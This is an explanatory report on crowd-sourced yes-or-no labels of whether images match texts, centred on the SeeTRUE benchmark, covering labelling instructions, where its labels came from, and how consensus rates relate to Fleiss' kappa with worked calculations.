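# Crowd-sourced human labels of image-text match: consensus, chance agreement and Fleiss' kappa

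## What crowd labels of image-text match are and what they are for

Crowd-sourced labels of image-text match are yes-or-no answers from paid online workers about whether a given image shows what a given text says. Researchers collect thousands of these labels to evaluate software that generates images from text, software that describes images, and software that scores the output of the other two.

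People disagree about whether a text matches an image, so researchers usually ask several people to label each image-text pair and then report how well they agreed. The running example here is SeeTRUE, a benchmark of 31,855 pairs introduced in *What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023). It combines older datasets with new pairs, each labeled by three people. All three gave the same answer in 80% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.722.

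### What counts as a match

Everything in the text has to be in the image, but the image can contain things the text leaves out, so "a dog" matches a photo of a dog asleep on a sofa beside a lamp. Yarom and colleagues took this logic from textual entailment, the language research task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. They replaced the first sentence with an image, so a pair matches if somebody could infer the text from the image.

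*Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) uses a photograph of two adults teaching a small child to ice skate at an outdoor rink to instruct its workers. The caption "Two adults are teaching a young child how to ice skate" clearly matches the photograph, and "A dog is running on the beach" clearly does not.

Hodosh and colleagues told their workers to accept the caption "Two adults and a kid are rollerblading outside" for a photo of ice skaters, because rollerblading is close enough to ice skating. They also accepted a caption that put the skaters in pink clothes and one that got the number of adults wrong. Under their rule, minor details could be wrong as long as the sentence described the photo well enough. SeeTRUE asked its workers a stricter question: "Does the image present all the details described in the text correctly?" Taken literally, that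 question calls for a "no" on the rollerblading caption. The correct label for the same photo and caption therefore depends on the instructions, and a benchmark's labels are incomplete without the question its workers answered.

Even a strict question leaves some doubtful cases. Yarom and colleagues note as a limitation of their work that a yes-or-no decision can be hard for humans too.

Papers mostly call this property "image-text alignment". This report uses "match" to avoid confusion with AI alignment in the safety sense, which is the unrelated problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. An image of a red cup has poor image-text alignment if the prompt asked for a blue one.

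### What researchers do with the labels

The most obvious use of these labels is scoring text-to-image generators, which produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. There is no single correct picture to compare against, because many different pictures could match a prompt such as "a blue cup and a green cell phone". So researchers give the same prompts to several generators, ask people which pictures fit, and rank the generators by the answers.

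Recent evaluations often collect more than a yes-or-no label. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which tests generators on long and complicated prompts, had people rate images on four dimensions and averaged three ratings for each image into a single human score. *TerraVis* (2026) had three workers rate each image from five generators. They judged whether the picture is consistent with how the world works, rather than whether it fits its prompt, but the method is the same. The study needed 13,500 ratings at about eight cents each, or a little over $1,000 in total, and this low price is a large part of why researchers use crowds.

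Captioning software works in the opposite direction, taking an image and writing the text. For years most researchers graded captions automatically by counting the words each one shared with a caption that a person wrote for the same image. This can fail because valid captions may share very few words. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives three valid captions of one image that have no content words in common. One mentions Lego toys in a desert, another describes a pyramid and its royal statues, and the third is about people with a dog near a monument. Any of them would score badly if graded by its overlap with another, but a person who can see the image can judge each caption against the image itself.

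Testing automatic judges has become a more important use of crowd labels. An automatic judge is a model that decides, in place of a person, whether an image matches a text. Such judges exist because human labelling doesn't scale. For example, *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators can follow prompts that rule something out, such as "a non-red cup". Eleven generator set-ups produced 211,200 images, and people labelled 600 of them. The researchers checked that their automatic scorer agreed with the human labels on those 600 images, then used it to score the whole collection.

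So many results that no human checked can depend on a small set of human labels. Yarom and colleagues used their two judges to rank generators, and also to pick the best image out of several candidates for one prompt. For future work, they proposed using such judges to filter training data or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training pushes a model towards whatever earns a higher score. If a generator learns from a judge that researchers picked because it agreed with crowd workers, the workers' habits can carry over to the generator. For example, if the workers tend to miss a wrong count of objects, the judge that copies them best will miss it too, and the generator will get full marks for drawing four candles when the prompt said five.

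Researchers still use SeeTRUE's labels this way. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies how to tune the instructions given to model judges, uses them as one of four sets of human judgements in its experiments. Some researchers now use stronger models as the reference instead. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) validated a judge on 1,000 images labelled by GPT-6 Sol, some of which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled. This is much cheaper, but somebody still has to find out how good the stronger model's labels are.

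### Why several people label each pair

The people who do this work are called workers or annotators, though "annotators" also covers experts. For most of this period, the standard place to find workers was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Kauffman, who did this work full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that it launched in late 2005 and that more than 500,000 people signed up. She describes the pay as typically poor.

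A vote is one worker's yes or no on one pair. A single vote is weak evidence, because the worker may have misread the text, clicked the wrong button, or rushed because the task paid less than a cent. The worker may also have looked carefully and judged a doubtful case, like the rollerblading caption, differently from other workers. There is no way to tell from one vote. A second vote can reveal a disagreement, and a third can settle it, since three people choosing between two answers cannot tie. The answer that more than half of the workers gave becomes the pair's majority label. In most benchmarks, later users see only this label, so they can't tell a pair with three yes votes from a pair with two.

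Labels can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is how consistently other workers would give the same answers if they labelled the pairs again, and validity is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. Suppose three workers follow the lenient instructions from 2013 and all accept the rollerblading caption. Another three would probably accept it too, so the label is very reliable. But it is wrong for a benchmark that claims to test whether every detail is right, and asking more workers to follow the same instructions would not correct it.

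Agreement between workers is evidence about how reliable their labels are. High agreement does not show that the labels are valid, but votes that are close to random cannot be a valid measure of anything.

### Why raw agreement is misleading

How often workers agree is not enough to report on its own, because workers who don't look at the pictures will also agree quite often. Three workers who flip coins will all give the same answer on about a quarter of the pairs, which is why Yarom and colleagues mention this 25% next to their 80% agreement.

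Three workers who guess "yes" or "no" with equal probability will all agree on a quarter of the pairs, but chance agreement can be much higher. Suppose nearly every pair in a batch matches, and the workers notice and start clicking "yes" at random 95% of the time without looking. All three will agree on about 86% of the pairs, which is higher than SeeTRUE's 80%, even though their labels contain no information about which pairs match. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of the values that appear in generated images, also warns that agreement can be high while kappa is low when one answer dominates.

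Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by taking the agreement that random voting would produce, given how often the workers say "yes" overall, and measuring how far the actual agreement gets from there towards perfect agreement. Zero means that the workers agreed no more than chance would predict, and one means that they never disagreed. The random clickers above would score about zero despite their 86%. SeeTRUE's kappa of 0.722 means that its workers' agreement was about 72% of the way from chance to perfect. Two related coefficients are Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels, such as a judge's and the human majority's, and Krippendorff's alpha, which can also handle missing votes and graded scales.

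### From Flickr photographs to generated images

Crowd labels of image-text match go back at least to Hodosh and colleagues' work on Flickr8k, a collection of 8,000 photographs with captions written by people. They had 30 systems that matched captions to photos, and checking the top results of all of them meant judging 113,006 pairs. Their careful procedure, in which 21 adults, mostly local graduate students, scored pairs from 1 to 4, was far too slow for this. They instead filtered out the pairs that were very unlikely to match and sent the rest to Mechanical Turk, where workers ticked the captions that described each photo. Three workers judged each pair, at a total cost of 0.9 cents per pair. When a caption counted as correct if at least two of the three workers had ticked it, the labels agreed with the careful scores at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard word-overlap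 scores, reached only 0.52 and 0.51 when the caption under test wasn't among the reference captions.

Human evaluation of captions became rarer in the years that followed. Berger and colleagues reviewed 314 captioning papers and found that every paper from 2010 to 2014 used human evaluation, but that the practice declined from 2015 on, after the release of a very large caption dataset. Only 94 of the 314 used it, and only 6 of those 94 reported how well the annotators agreed. Image generators then created a new use for human labels. SeeTRUE mixed real photographs with synthetic images, and human captions with ones that a language model had altered to contradict the picture. By October 2026 Elfatairy and colleagues were asking a separate yes-or-no question about every object and every statement in a prompt, again with three votes on each. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in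 Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) argues that one question per image is no longer enough, at least for lettering inside images, because once generators get most of the letters right, a single "correct" or "incorrect" label misses nearly all the useful detail. Researchers can no longer repeat the Flickr8k or SeeTRUE labelling with the same pool of workers, because both used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which was set to close permanently on September 30, 2026.

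### What a kappa near 0.7 is worth

That leaves later users with the labels and a line or two about agreement, and the adjectives in those lines are not much help. Yarom and colleagues call their 0.722 a good level of agreement. In a single sentence, *TerraVis* reports alphas of 0.686 and 0.513 on its two sets of images and calls the agreement high.

A reader who sees a reported kappa near 0.7 for a benchmark would also want to know how many of the majority labels are wrong, or whether two generators would rank in the same order if three other people had voted. If all three workers agreed on 80% of SeeTRUE's pairs, then about 1,700 of the 8,527 pairs in the agreement figures have labels decided by a two-to-one vote. Such pairs could easily account for the whole difference between two automatic judges whose scores are a couple of points apart.

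## From an image and a text to three yes/no answers

SeeTRUE's agreement figures, 80% and 0.722, cover only the 8,527 pairs that Yarom and colleagues sent to crowd workers. The other 23,328 pairs already had labels that someone else had made by different methods. How meaningful the figures are depends partly on what the workers saw when they voted and how they understood the question.

### Where the pairs came from

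SeeTRUE has seven parts, and three of them are older datasets. SNLI-VE pairs photographs with sentences that are true, false or impossible to settle from the photo. Each Winoground example has two images and two captions that use almost the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". EditBench has prompts, the images that several generators made from them, and ratings of how well each image fits its prompt.

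Yarom and colleagues built the other four parts. For two of them, they used the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen to make images from text. The text came from COCO, a large collection of photographs with human captions, and DrawBench, a list of prompts for testing generators. A generated image might not match its text, so workers had to supply every label.

For COCO-Con and PickaPic-Con, Yarom and colleagues kept the image and altered the text. PaLM, a language model, wrote several versions of each caption that contradicted it. A second model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, picked the version that contradicted the original most strongly. For example, PaLM changed the knife to a spoon in "a knife sitting next to carrots on top of a cutting board". This method produces labels without human help, since the original caption should match the image and the altered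 one should not, but workers still voted on all the test pairs.

| Part | Text | Image | Pairs | Matches | Who supplied the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE | human | photograph | 17,901 | 33.3% | older dataset |
| Winoground | human | photograph | 1,600 | 50% | older dataset |
| EditBench | human | generated | 3,827 | 36.9% | older dataset |
| DrawBench | human | generated | 1,968 | 55.7% | three workers |
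| COCO t2i | human | generated | 2,586 | 63.6% | three workers |
| COCO-Con | human, some altered by a model | photograph | 1,992 | 52.7% | three workers, after a machine |
| PickaPic-Con | written by a model | generated | 1,981 | 44.1% | three workers, after a machine |

### What each worker did

For each image-text pair in SeeTRUE, three Mechanical Turk workers answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the image shows every detail of the text correctly. Yarom and colleagues asked anyone who clicked "No" to describe the main error, hoping this would make the answers more careful.

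It also makes "No" more work than "Yes", so unsure workers may have clicked "Yes" on some doubtful pairs to reach the next one sooner. Yarom and colleagues don't report a test of this. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem when they relabelled part of SNLI-VE for *e-SNLI-VE*, because their workers had to highlight the decisive words and write an explanation for every answer.

*Mismatch Quest* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) later used such descriptions to test models that explain what is wrong with a pair. It reports that every mismatched pair taken from SeeTRUE has three human descriptions. Gordon and colleagues used a language model to merge the descriptions into one statement, showed the result to three new workers, and kept the 66% of cases that all three approved. If the descriptions come from the original votes, a pair can only have three of them when all three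 workers clicked "No". Pairs that workers rejected by two votes to one would then be missing, and the new test set would be easier than SeeTRUE.

Workers had to be in the US, the UK, Australia or New Zealand and have more than 5,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate above 98%. They then took a qualification test of five pairs from the dataset. Yarom and colleagues give no pass mark, but a worker who guessed at random would get all five right only about 3% of the time. A test that short can screen out people who don't look at the pictures, but it is much less likely to catch someone who looks carefully and still accepts a text that gives the wrong number of objects.

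Yarom and colleagues paid 15 to 18 dollars an hour, which is eight to ten cents for a vote that takes twenty seconds. Hodosh and colleagues paid 0.9 cents for all three votes on a Flickr8k pair, but they kept testing their workers throughout. One photo in every six was a control with known answers, and they only used workers who got at least 70% of the controls right. Yarom and colleagues describe no such checks after the entry test.

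Workers could also tick a box to mark an image or text as offensive, and Yarom and colleagues discarded those pairs. Two of the researchers also went through the images by hand.

### Every detail, or a close resemblance

SeeTRUE's question fits its strict definition of a match, but under the instructions in the paper's appendix, workers should imagine a description of the image, compare it with the given text, and answer "Yes" if the two "closely resemble each other".

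A worker can follow this procedure faithfully and still give an answer that is wrong by the definition. For example, a generator might respond to the DrawBench prompt "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant" by drawing the zebra on the left. A worker who looks at the picture and thinks "a zebra standing next to a fire hydrant" has a description that closely resembles the prompt, so they click "Yes". The correct answer is "No", because the zebra is on the wrong side. Counting has the same problem. If the text says five candles and the worker's imagined description is "some candles on a cake", the worker can make the comparison without counting the candles.

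Workers who go by resemblance could also make the opposite mistake, because resemblance works the same in both directions and the definition doesn't. They could reject the text "a dog" for the photo of the dog asleep on the sofa, because the text doesn't look much like a full description of the photo.

Two careful workers could therefore disagree on a pair just because one followed the question and the other followed the instructions. Worse, all three could judge by resemblance and agree on the wrong answer, which would raise the agreement figures. Yarom and colleagues credit their "comprehensive guidelines" for the high agreement, but they had no comparison group of workers without the guidelines.

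### What workers did with the machine-made labels

COCO-Con gives some evidence about which rule the workers followed, because an altered caption usually resembles the true one closely. "A spoon sitting next to carrots" is one word away from a correct description of the knife photo. A worker judging by resemblance could easily accept it, even though the correct answer to the question is no.

The human labels agreed with the machine-made ones on 94% of COCO-Con. Even in the worst case for the strict rule, where the remaining 6% are all altered captions that the workers accepted, they would still have rejected about 89% of the altered captions. By the same arithmetic, they accepted at least 90% of the machine-labelled matches, even though human-written captions for COCO photos leave out most of what is in them. So on these pairs the workers mostly did what the question asked, whatever the instructions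 were.

This is good evidence for COCO-Con, but it may not carry over to harder details. The second model had picked the strongest contradiction available each time, and a spoon in place of a knife is easier to notice than a zebra on the wrong side. DrawBench includes prompts with these harder details, but it has no machine-made labels to check against. It also has the lowest agreement of the four parts, with a kappa of 0.66. Workers may have judged positions and counts differently from one another, but images that are hard to read could also have lowered agreement.

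On PickaPic-Con the human and machine labels agreed only 77% of the time, differing on roughly 455 pairs, compared with about 120 in COCO-Con. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two parts were made. People wrote the COCO captions, but for PickaPic-Con the captioning model BLIP2 described a generated image, and PaLM then altered the description. The model that checked the alteration compared the two texts but was not given the image. If BLIP2 called a knife a spoon and PaLM changed the spoon to a knife, the "original" caption would be wrong and the "altered" one right.

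Human votes could correct such errors only in the test pairs. Yarom and colleagues also trained one of their own judges on 44,000 pairs from COCO-Con and 3,500 from PickaPic-Con. If the machine-made labels on those training pairs were wrong as often as the workers thought they were on the test pairs, the judge was trained on more than 3,000 wrong labels.

### The lenient rule for Flickr8k

Each Flickr8k task had six photos with ten captions each, plus a box for "No caption is correct". Hodosh and colleagues told workers that "The captions do not have to be perfect", which is why the rollerblading caption and the wrong number of adults were accepted. Workers were supposed to reject captions with major errors, such as one that put the ice skaters on a sunny beach. Each example of an acceptable caption has a single minor error, so workers had to decide how many to allow.

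The researchers deliberately made the crowd rule lenient, so that a caption with only minor errors could still count as a "yes". Such a caption would score a 3 on the 1-to-4 scale they used for their slower expert judging, where a 4 means that the sentence contains no errors and a 3 allows one moderate error or a few minor ones.

Some pairs got both kinds of judgement, so we can see how much difference the rule makes. The crowd accepted 98.6% of the captions to which all three experts gave a perfect 4. But of the captions that at least two of the three workers accepted, only 55.9% had a 4 from every expert, or 65.4% if one expert is allowed to give a 3. Applying the strict rule to the same captions would therefore turn between a third and nearly half of the "yes" labels into "no". The proportion would differ for another mix of captions, but it is far larger than the effect of a few careless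 workers.

Researchers still use the Flickr8k crowd votes to test automatic caption scorers. *CLIPScore* (2021) and *DISCODE* (2025) each introduce a scorer and compare it with the share of "yes" votes on about 48,000 of these pairs. Penalizing a caption for getting the number of skaters wrong will hurt a scorer's results on Flickr8k but improve them on SeeTRUE. A paper that reports good results on both has tested its scorer against two definitions of a match.

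### How three labels become two

SNLI-VE has a third answer, neutral. Do and colleagues define a sentence as entailed if the image gives enough evidence that it is true, contradicted if the image gives enough evidence that it is false, and neutral otherwise. In one of their examples, a man is cooking in his apartment. "An Asian man is cooking" is entailed, but "An Asian man is cooking dumplings" is neutral because the picture isn't clear enough to show what he is making.

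In SeeTRUE, Yarom and colleagues merged neutral with contradicted, so only an entailed sentence counts as a match and "cannot tell" becomes "No". They took this policy from *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for checking whether one text is consistent with another, which converted 11 datasets to two labels in the same way. *TRUE* used two labels because most of the datasets had no finer ones, and because two labels make datasets comparable and suit people who want to filter out bad outputs. It also argues that finer labels will be useful only once models have improved enough that coarse ones are insufficient.

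The merger makes sense for image generators. If the prompt includes dumplings and nobody can see any, the generator hasn't followed the prompt. But "No" now covers both images that show the wrong thing and images too blurry to show anything, and somebody trying to improve the generator would want to distinguish the two.

The merger is less clear-cut where workers did the labelling, because no researcher applied a rule afterwards. A worker who couldn't tell had to pick "Yes" or "No", and the instructions don't cover this case. The instructions in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), for a similar task with two texts, do specify that a statement is inconsistent if it contains information the source cannot support. Without such a rule, some unsure workers may answer "Yes" and others "No".

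Ambiguous pairs are common in this kind of data. When three *e-SNLI-VE* researchers independently labelled 100 random SNLI-VE pairs, all three agreed on only 54. They traced the ambiguity to sentences about emotions ("angry people"), sentences about taste ("the sign is ugly") and vague words like "crowded". They dropped any pair that three workers labelled in three different ways, which removed 5.5% of the test pairs they were relabelling. SeeTRUE has no such filter, so even a very ambiguous pair gets a label that looks as definite as any other.

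*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) treats "cannot tell" in the opposite way. It keeps "not enough information" as a separate label, and when annotators disagree, a definite verdict overrides it, because the person who gave the verdict had evidence for it. If one annotator finds support for a claim and two can't tell, the claim is labeled as supported, whereas in SeeTRUE the pair would be a mismatch if the two doubtful voters clicked "No". Which policy is better depends on why people can't tell. If one person spotted a small flag in the background that the other two missed, the single vote is the right one.

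The merger also interacts with errors in SNLI-VE. The dataset takes sentence pairs from a text dataset, in which the first sentence was originally a photo's caption, and replaces that sentence with the photo while keeping the original labels. A photo contains more than its caption, so a sentence that the caption left open may be plainly true or false in the photo. Do and colleagues checked 150 neutral pairs by hand and found that 30.6% were mislabelled. After workers relabelled the neutral pairs, about 62% remained neutral, 21% became contradicted and 17% became entailed.

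Merging the labels makes the 21% harmless, since neutral and contradicted both become "No". The 17% are a problem because they are matches that also become "No". SeeTRUE seems to contain these errors. In its SNLI-VE part, 33.3% of pairs are matches, the same share as in the uncorrected dataset, whereas the corrected version has 39%. If a third of the 17,901 pairs are neutral, about 1,000 pairs have the wrong label, and a judge loses points for answering them correctly.

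### Which labels have agreement figures

The 8,527 pairs with agreement figures are 27% of SeeTRUE. SNLI-VE makes up 56%, and nobody checked its labels against the photos. The kappa of 0.722 does not apply to those labels, because the workers whose agreement it measures never voted on SNLI-VE pairs.

Winoground's labels follow from how its puzzles were built, and Yarom and colleagues cite an earlier result in which people chose the right caption for an image 89.5% of the time. So people do not always recover labels, even those fixed by design. The summary table in the SeeTRUE paper marks EditBench as newly labelled, but the text and the agreement figures include only the other four newly labelled parts.

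Yarom and colleagues rank judges by a plain average over the seven parts of SeeTRUE, so the three parts with no agreement figures make up three sevenths of the weight in a judge's overall score.

In a second error involving EditBench, the text gives DrawBench the lowest share of matches among the newly labelled parts, at 36.9%, but the table gives 36.9% for EditBench and 55.7% for DrawBench. Yarom and colleagues did not correct the discrepancy in the version they published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Recalculating the kappa for DrawBench requires the correct share, since chance agreement depends on how often workers say "yes".

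## Consensus, chance and the calculation of Fleiss' kappa

When three workers each answer yes or no about a pair, the pair can get three, two, one or no yes votes. SeeTRUE's 80% consensus and its kappa of 0.722 both summarize how many of the 8,527 pairs got each result. Yarom and colleagues don't report these four counts, but a reader can work out much about them from the two summaries with basic algebra.

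### Unanimity, majority and pairwise agreement

The unanimity rate, U, is the share of pairs on which all workers gave the same answer. Yarom and colleagues call this consensus. It is a harsh measure for large groups, because a pair on which one of ten workers dissents counts the same as a pair on which they split five to five.

A majority is much easier to reach. Three yes/no votes always produce one, so a benchmark with three workers per pair has a majority label for every pair even if the workers were guessing. The majority rate is hardly more informative when there is a third possible answer. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an image generator draw pictures that language models had planned in words, then asked three people per comparison which of two pictures they preferred, with ties allowed. The three reached a majority on 158 of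 160 comparisons (98.8%), but three people picking at random among three equally likely answers would reach one 78% of the time.

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly drawn votes on the same image-text pair match, averaged over all pairs. Three votes can be compared in three ways. All three comparisons match if the workers are unanimous, and one matches if they split two to one. SeeTRUE's workers were unanimous on 80% of pairs and split on the other 20%, so its pairwise agreement is about 87% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3).

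The same votes give 100%, 87% or 80% agreement, depending on how agreement is defined. Warrens (2012), in *On the Equivalence of Multirater Kappas Based on 2-Agreement and 3-Agreement*, describes pairwise agreement and unanimity as the two ends of a range. Rules between these ends use three or four raters at a time from a larger group.

### Why more workers means less unanimity

Once workers disagree about an image-text pair, a fourth or fifth worker can't make the labels unanimous. The share of unanimous pairs can therefore only fall or stay the same as a group grows, however careful the new workers are.

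How far unanimous agreement on SeeTRUE would fall with five workers instead of three depends on where the disagreement comes from. If every pair is equally hard and each worker gives the less popular answer about 7% of the time, three workers all agree on 80% of pairs and five on 69%. If workers always get 73% of the pairs right and flip coins on the other 27%, three workers still all agree on 80%, but five agree on 75%. As long as workers vote independently, any other mix of easy and hard pairs that gives 80% for three workers gives between 69% and 75% for five.

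So a benchmark that reports 72% consensus among five workers may have labels as consistent as SeeTRUE's. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem, because in both imagined cases it is 87% whether three people vote or five.

Using fewer workers per pair raises the expected consensus rate. If Yarom and colleagues had hired two workers per pair instead of three, they could have expected a rate of about 87% from the same people doing the same work.

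Researchers with five votes per pair can still calculate a rate to compare with a three-worker agreement rate. There are ten ways to pick three of the five votes, and the rate is the share of those selections in which all three votes agree. That share is four in ten if the votes split four to one, and one in ten if they split three to two.

### How often guessers agree

The 25% that Yarom and colleagues mention alongside their 80% is the probability that three coin flips all land the same way, since two of the eight equally likely outcomes do so.

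Real workers needn't say yes half the time. Call the yes share p. Three random votes come out split if one worker says no and two say yes, or the reverse. The dissenter can be any of the three, so the chance of a split is

3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² = 3p(1 − p)

and the chance of unanimity is whatever is left:

1 − 3p(1 − p)

The probability that three yes/no voters all agree by chance is therefore 25% when p is 0.5, 28% when p is 0.6 and 73% when p is 0.9. The minimum is 25%, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. That is a reasonable estimate for SeeTRUE, where matches make up a little over half of the pairs that workers labelled.

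The 25% figure applies only to yes/no votes. With three equally popular answers, three raters would all agree by chance one time in nine, or 11%. The three *e-SNLI-VE* researchers who agreed on 54 of 100 SNLI-VE pairs were choosing between three labels, so comparing their 54% directly with SeeTRUE's 80% understates their agreement, although it is still much worse.

By the same reasoning, two random votes agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is one half. Fleiss' kappa uses this figure for chance agreement because it is calculated from pairwise agreement. A paper can therefore report a "chance agreement" of 25% in one sentence and, in the next, a kappa calculated with a chance agreement of about 50% for the same dataset.

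### Fleiss' formula, term by term

Kappa originally measured agreement between a fixed pair of raters. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended it to studies where every item has the same number of raters, but not necessarily the same people. This suits crowd work, where a different trio of workers may label each image.

*Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) gives the formula for two categories. The calculation below is in this report's terms, with N pairs, n votes on each pair, and y yes votes on a given pair.

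1. Add up all the yes votes and divide by the total number of votes, N × n. This is the yes share, p.
2. For each pair, work out the share of comparisons that agree: [y(y − 1) + (n − y)(n − y − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].
3. Average that share over all the pairs. This is the pairwise agreement, A.
4. Work out the chance agreement, C = p² + (1 − p)².
5. Kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The second step calculates how often two votes on the same image-text pair agree. If y of the n votes are yes, there are n(n − 1) ways to pick one vote and then another. Both votes are yes in y(y − 1) of these and no in (n − y)(n − y − 1). For two yes votes and one no, the result is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one third, the same score as before.

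The last step writes the distance from chance agreement, C, to perfect agreement as 1 − C. If the observed agreement, A, is below C, kappa is negative, which means that the workers agreed less than random voting would predict.

### Ten pairs by hand

In an invented example, ten image-text pairs receive three votes each. All three votes are yes for five pairs and no for three pairs. One of the other two pairs gets two yes votes and one no vote, and the other gets one yes vote and two no votes.

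| Votes | Number of pairs | Yes votes | Comparisons that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 5 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 10 | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Eight of the ten pairs are unanimous, so U is 0.8. The yes share is 18/30, or 0.6. Pairwise agreement is 26/30, or 0.867. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², which is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. So

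kappa = (0.867 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.347 / 0.48 = 0.722

Ten pairs are enough to reproduce both the consensus rate and the kappa that Yarom and colleagues report for SeeTRUE.

Mixing unanimous and pairwise agreement in the kappa formula gives misleading results. Using the unanimity rate with the pairwise chance figure gives (0.8 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58, which is much too low. Using pairwise agreement with the chance of unanimity, which is 0.28 when p is 0.6, gives 0.81, which is too high.

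If both figures refer to unanimity, though, the result is necessarily the same: (0.8 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.722.

### With three yes/no votes, consensus and kappa are the same evidence

Under Fleiss' formula, a split pair scores one third, so it loses two thirds compared with a unanimous pair. The shortfall in pairwise agreement is therefore always two thirds of the share of split pairs:

1 − A = (2/3)(1 − U)

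Chance agreement also has a shortfall, which is the probability that two random votes differ:

1 − C = 2p(1 − p)

Kappa is one minus the first shortfall divided by the second, so

kappa = 1 − (1 − U) / [3p(1 − p)]

The ten pairs have a U of 0.8 and a p of 0.6, so kappa is 1 − 0.2/0.72 = 0.722. The denominator is the chance that three random votes split, so kappa is one minus the ratio of split pairs to the number expected from guessing. SeeTRUE's workers split on a little over a quarter as many pairs as guessers would have.

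Warrens proved more generally that, for yes/no ratings by any number of raters, a kappa based on pairs of raters equals one based on groups of three. His proof covers coefficients that allow each rater a separate proportion of yes ratings, and he notes that the result also holds when the ratings are pooled, as in Fleiss' formula.

The consensus rate and kappa are therefore not independent support for each other, because the consensus rate and the yes share together determine kappa. Yarom and colleagues report the 80% consensus and then introduce the kappa of 0.722 with "Furthermore", as if it were a further finding, but it involved no second test of the labels. Kappa is still useful when the yes share is lopsided. At a p of 0.9, the same 80% consensus would mean a kappa of only 0.26.

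The identity can also be used to estimate numbers that a paper doesn't report. Before collecting preferences, Luo and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 240 drawings was faithful to its written plan, which is close to SeeTRUE's question. By majority vote 74.6% passed, and the pass/fail kappa was 0.637, but they give no consensus rate for this step. Using 0.746 for p gives a consensus rate of about 79%, and the rate must lie between 76% and 83% whichever way the split votes leaned. These judges were therefore unanimous about as often as SeeTRUE's workers, and most of the gap between their kappa of 0.637 and SeeTRUE's 0.722 comes from their larger share of passes.

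This calculation can also catch mismatched numbers. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, kappa for three yes/no votes can't be higher than 1 − (1 − U)/0.75, which is 0.733 for a consensus rate of 80%. In their preference study, Luo and colleagues report 73.8% unanimity and a kappa of 0.690, which is above the yes/no limit of 0.65. The kappa can be higher because people could also call a tie. With three answers in use, random votes agree less often, so the same unanimity gives a higher kappa. Even if the write-up hadn't mentioned ties, the calculation would have shown that the question had more than two answers.

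### Where the shortcut stops working

With more than three workers, the consensus rate no longer determines kappa, because workers can disagree in more than one way. Five workers can split four to one, which gives a pairwise agreement of 0.6, or three to two, which gives 0.4, but both splits count as non-unanimous in the consensus rate.

The table shows what an 80% consensus rate is worth for groups of different sizes, if half of all votes are yes.

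| Workers per pair | Unanimity from coin flips | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 25% | 87% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 87% to 90% | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 88% to 92% | 0.76 to 0.84 |

A paper that reports "80% consensus" without the number of workers could mean anything from 0.60 to 0.84 on this table.

Warrens gives two invented data sets in which two versions of kappa rank the groups of raters in opposite orders. In both, four raters are unanimous on 10 of 15 cases. In the first, they split three to one on the other five cases, and the pairwise kappa is 0.645. In the second, they split two to two, and the pairwise kappa falls to 0.564. A kappa that credits only four-way unanimity rises from 0.599 to 0.625. On real data, the difference between the two versions can be tiny. For four pathologists who classified 30 breast lesions, both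 round to 0.802.

### SeeTRUE's agreement table

Yarom and colleagues also report unanimity and kappa separately for the four parts that workers labelled, so the identity can be tested on each part. They don't publish the share of yes votes, which the identity requires, but they do publish the share of pairs labelled as matches, which is a decent substitute.

The two shares differ only because of split pairs. A pair with two yes votes out of three counts as 1 in the published share but 2/3 in the vote share, and a pair with one yes vote counts as 0 and 1/3 respectively. If every split pair leaned the same way, the stand-in would be off by a third of the share of split pairs, which is about seven percentage points for SeeTRUE. Usually the two kinds of split will partly cancel, so the error will be smaller.

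| Part | Unanimous | Labelled as matches | Kappa from the identity | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 76% | 55.7% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| DrawBench, other published share | 76% | 36.9% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| COCO t2i | 78% | 63.6% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| COCO-Con | 86% | 52.7% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PickaPic-Con | 77% | 44.1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All four | 80% | 54.7% | 0.73 | 0.72 |

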